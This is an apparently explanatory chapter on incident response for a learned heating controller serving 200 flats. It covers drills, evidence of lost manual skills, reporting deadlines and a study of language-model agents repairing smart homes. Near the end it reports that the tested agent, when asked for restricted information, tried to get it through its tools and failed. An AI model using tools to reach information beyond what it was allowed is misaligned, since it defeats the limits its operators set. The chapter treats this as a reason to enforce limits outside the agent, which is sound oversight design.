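The team reopens the incident if a flat on the repaired controller falls below 17.5 °C and nobody has explained the drop within a day, or if new evidence contradicts the recorded cause. The building goes back on thermostats and the team returns to step 5 with the old records. Staff don't have to prove first that the same fault has come back. Opening a new ticket each time could make repeated failures of one repair look like small, unrelated faults.

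The requirement of 30 freezing nights before closure comes from the same arithmetic as the school-bus fix. Suppose flats went cold on three of ten freezing nights before the repair, a rate of 0.3 a night. After ten freezing nights with no cold flats, the 95 per cent upper bound on the new rate is 3/10, the same as the old rate, so the repair may have changed nothing. After 30 such nights the bound is 0.1, a reduction of at least two thirds. If the repair ships in February and only 12 freezing nights follow, the incident stays open until the next winter, because warm weather can't test the repair.

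### When everyone thinks someone else can switch it off

Suppose the contracts don't say who may switch off the controller. At 1 a.m. the engineer sees eight flats at 17 °C. She believes switching it off would void the vendor's guarantee, so she rings the vendor. The vendor's support desk only gives advice and wants the landlord's permission. The landlord's night line books repairs, and its staff assume the operator makes decisions about heating. Everyone waits for someone to call back. If the radiators are off and it is −10 °C outside, the flats will have cooled to about 15 °C by 4 a.m.

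Nobody in this case refused to act, and more staff would not have helped. CISA and its partners ask operators to define roles for everyone who develops, deploys or runs an AI system, partly to avoid confusion about who is responsible in an incident.

For the 200 flats, one contract clause could cover most of this. It would let any on-call engineer switch flats to thermostats without asking permission or voiding the guarantee, but only the incident lead could switch them back. The rules differ because switching to thermostats is easy and reversible, while returning to a faulty controller can leave people cold. If the lead didn't answer within ten minutes, a named deputy would take over.

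A vendor's technician in another city might see that the controller is offline and make the opposite mistake of restarting it remotely, thinking this will help. Disconnecting the controller in step 4 prevents this if the engineer can do it with a physical switch that doesn't depend on the vendor's server.

### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, the people named in the playbook talk through an invented incident. For this building it could take 90 minutes:

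1. A facilitator reads out the alarm: six flats are at 17 °C at 1 a.m.
2. Each person explains what they would do and rings the numbers they would need.
3. After 20 minutes, the facilitator announces that the incident lead isn't answering.
4. After 40 minutes, tenants "call" to complain of the cold while the dashboard shows 19 °C everywhere.
5. The group lists every delay, wrong number and unclear instruction, and gives each one an owner and a date.

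EPRI calls surprises like those in steps 3 and 4 "injects", and suggests a loss of communications, a power failure or a false alert. Some evidence suggests that surprise matters. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that they had to practise regularly. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when an emergency came in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergency came unexpectedly. A team that always rehearses the same cold night may learn to handle only that scenario.

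Power companies also take part in much larger exercises, such as GridEx in North America and Cyber Europe, which are both held every two years. North American reliability standards require power companies to test their cyber response and recovery plans, and a real incident, a tabletop exercise or an operational exercise can count as a test. EPRI recommends all of these but gives no figures on whether they shorten real outages. An operator can at least measure its own exercises by recording the time from alarm to fallback and the share of residents who received a message, then repeating the exercise after making changes.

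### Live switches to manual control

A tabletop exercise can't reveal a stuck valve, so staff have to switch the real building to thermostat control, preferably in October and in daylight. If the heating fails completely for two hours when it is 5 °C outside, a flat at 19 °C loses only about 0.7 °C. Residents should know the date, and the engineer should stop the test if any flat falls below 17.5 °C.

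Testing a sample of flats saves time but can miss faults. Suppose six of the 200 valves don't respond to their thermostats. A test of 20 flats chosen at random has about a 47 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Testing all 200 in October finds all six before winter, and if each takes 15 minutes to free, the caretaker needs an hour and a half.

### Evidence that people lose skills

CISA and its partners give no measurements to support their warning about lost manual skills. The best evidence comes from other fields and suggests that some skills fade more than others.

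In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different levels of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

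Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies done without AI in four Polish centres. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent only a few months afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop.

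Neither study involved heating engineers. If the pattern carries over, the caretaker will still know how to turn a valve after five years of automatic control, but may be slow to work out which of 200 valves to turn, or to notice that a thermometer is wrong. Drills should therefore include some diagnosis. For example, the facilitator could hide the dashboard and ask the caretaker to find the coldest flats from pipe temperatures and phone calls.

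### Reporting deadlines in late 2026

Some incidents also have to be reported to the authorities, and most of these duties don't depend on an attack.

| Duty | Who reports | Deadline | Attacker needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash report | Companies that NHTSA has named in its order | 5 days after notice of a severe crash; the 15th of the next month for lesser ones | No |
| US safety defect report | Maker of the vehicle or equipment | 5 working days after deciding that a safety defect exists | No |
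| EU AI Act, serious incident | Provider of a high-risk AI system | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act, exploited vulnerability | Maker of the product | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix is available | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act, severe incident | Maker of the product | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month after the 72-hour notification | No, but it must affect the product's security |
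| NIS2, significant incident | Medium and large organisations in sectors such as electricity, district heating and water, with some exceptions | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month after the 72-hour notification | No |

**US vehicles.** NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the crash-reporting rules. For a driverless car, a severe crash is one that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, hits a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or leaves a vehicle needing a tow. The rules apply only if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash. Notice can come from any source, including a news story the company hasn't verified, so an internal inquiry doesn't delay the reporting deadline.

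The order covers only crashes. NHTSA rejected requests to include near misses because of the extra work for companies. Companies therefore don't have to file a crash report when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance or drives past a school bus without hitting anything. The maker reports such events to the agency as defects only once it decides that there is a safety defect.

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents covers high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed the rules that define them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The rest of the Act, including the article on incident reports, has generally applied since 2 August 2026. That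 article seems to have little practical effect so far, and Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the postponed duties. The European Commission consulted on draft guidance in September 2025 but had not published a final version when the Forum updated its timeline after the July changes.

Once the duty takes effect, some serious-incident reports will go to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that this applies to the AI systems the Office supervises, which are those developed by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they are built on.

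Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an exploited vulnerability involves a malicious actor by definition, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), but a severe incident doesn't have to. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that an incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it lets malicious code run. The maker must state in its early warning whether it suspects a malicious act, which implies that some reportable incidents have other causes. A failed update that shuts down heating controllers might qualify, but a model that works as designed and predicts too little heat probably doesn't.

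The 24-hour deadline runs from when the maker is reasonably certain that a reportable event has happened, and weekends count. The maker files through a website that opened on 11 September 2026 and has no automatic interface yet, so a person must fill in the form. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a notification may be invalid if sent to the wrong national response team. Makers must also tell affected users, and a late or incomplete report can cost up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect*. These reports don't replace those due under NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of essential services, or under data protection law.

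If the 200 flats are in the EU and go cold because the model learned badly, there may be no legal deadline. The landlord isn't the maker and probably falls outside NIS2, though a district-heating company that supplies the building may be covered. Without a legal deadline, the playbook's time limits would be the only ones anyone has to meet. If there is any sign of an intruder, the engineer should tell the vendor within an hour, because the vendor may have a report due the next day.

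### How well AI agents recover a smart home

An AI agent could in principle replace the engineer at 3 a.m. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested six language models on two kinds of task for Home Assistant.

The ordinary tasks were 250 requests from the hardest category of HomeBench, an existing test. Each request involves several devices, and some contain an invalid instruction. The recovery tasks were 25 failures from a set that covers power cuts, conflicting sensor readings, automations that stop halfway and updates that need rolling back. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the recovery cases, and the researchers checked each one by hand.

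They ran every model in four ways. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, it answered after software had improved its instructions using worked examples. In the third, it worked as a ReAct agent, which reasons, acts and looks at the result before its next step. In the fourth, it worked as a Reflexion agent, which adds a check for repeated mistakes and writes notes to itself. The table gives F1 scores in per cent and omits results for the second method.

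| Model | Ordinary tasks, direct | Recovery, direct | Recovery, ReAct | Recovery, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.7 | 43.2 | 42.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 86.2 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 44.4 |
| Grok | 86.3 | 47.0 | 48.6 | 46.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.0 | 43.7 | 46.6 | 41.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 46.4 | 41.2 | 41.3 | 41.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.3 | 41.2 | 37.6 | 33.2 |

These scores compare the model's commands with an expected list, so they are not success rates. Suppose a recovery needs four commands and the agent sends five, of which two are right. Its precision is 0.4, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.44, close to the averages in the table. The agent has missed two necessary steps and sent the house three unnecessary commands. With an average F1 of 48.6 per cent, the model got at most 48.6 per cent of the cases completely right, and possibly far fewer.

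Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez conclude that agents did better than direct answers on recovery, and they recommend agents for that work. Their figures hardly support this. Averaged over the six models, ReAct scores 43.5, direct answers 43.4 and Reflexion 42.3. With only 25 cases, the margin of error on most scores is 7 to 10 points.

The scoring may also be too strict. Gemma does far worse than Grok on ordinary tasks but comes within six points of it on recovery when both answer directly, possibly because a failure can have several good remedies and the test accepts only those on its list. The researchers also chose models partly for low cost, so stronger ones might do better. For now, the results don't support letting an agent handle a cold building alone.

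### Human approval or bounded automatic repair

An operator can require a person to approve every change an agent makes, or let the agent make a short list of safe changes without approval. A small calculation shows how the two options differ, though Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez didn't compare them.

Suppose an agent proposes 40 changes a month and 12 are wrong. Each wrong change, such as closing a valve, leaves a flat cold all night and costs £500. A careful reviewer who stops 90 per cent of the mistakes lets through an average of 1.2 a month, which costs £600. A reviewer who has just woken up and stops only half lets through six, which costs £3,000. If the agent can only switch flats to thermostat control and nobody reviews its changes, all 12 mistakes happen, but each wastes about 50p of gas, for a total of about £6.

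Requiring approval for the agent's actions reduces the number of mistakes. Bounding those actions reduces the harm each mistake does, but it also means the agent can't repair much. Approval takes time, too. A 40-minute wait for a reviewer is acceptable when the heating fails, because a flat at 17 °C cools by less than half a degree in that time on a −10 °C night. It would be unacceptable for a gas leak, which needs a simple automatic shut-off.

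CISA and its partners advise limiting AI's active control of operational technology without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. For the 200 flats, a sensible division would be:

- **Automatic:** moving up to four flats a night to their thermostats
- **With approval:** changing valve limits, target temperatures, rules or the model
- **Never:** disabling alarms or safety valves, or returning a flat to the learned controller

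The automatic part of the playbook is step 1, which an ordinary program can do without a language model. An agent is more useful for searching logs, suggesting causes and drafting messages, where a person can check its work before anything physical happens. Automatic repairs can hide a fault, so the engineer should visit a flat whose thermostat needs repairing three times in a week, even if the tenant was never cold.

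The limits on an agent have to be enforced outside it. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez gave their agent a temporary access token that a user could revoke at any time, and tools that didn't reach the operating system or network settings. When they asked the agent for restricted information, it tried to get it through these tools and failed. They also kept critical devices out of the test home. In the 200 flats, revoking the agent's token belongs in step 4, along with disconnecting the controller, and staff should practise it in the October drill.
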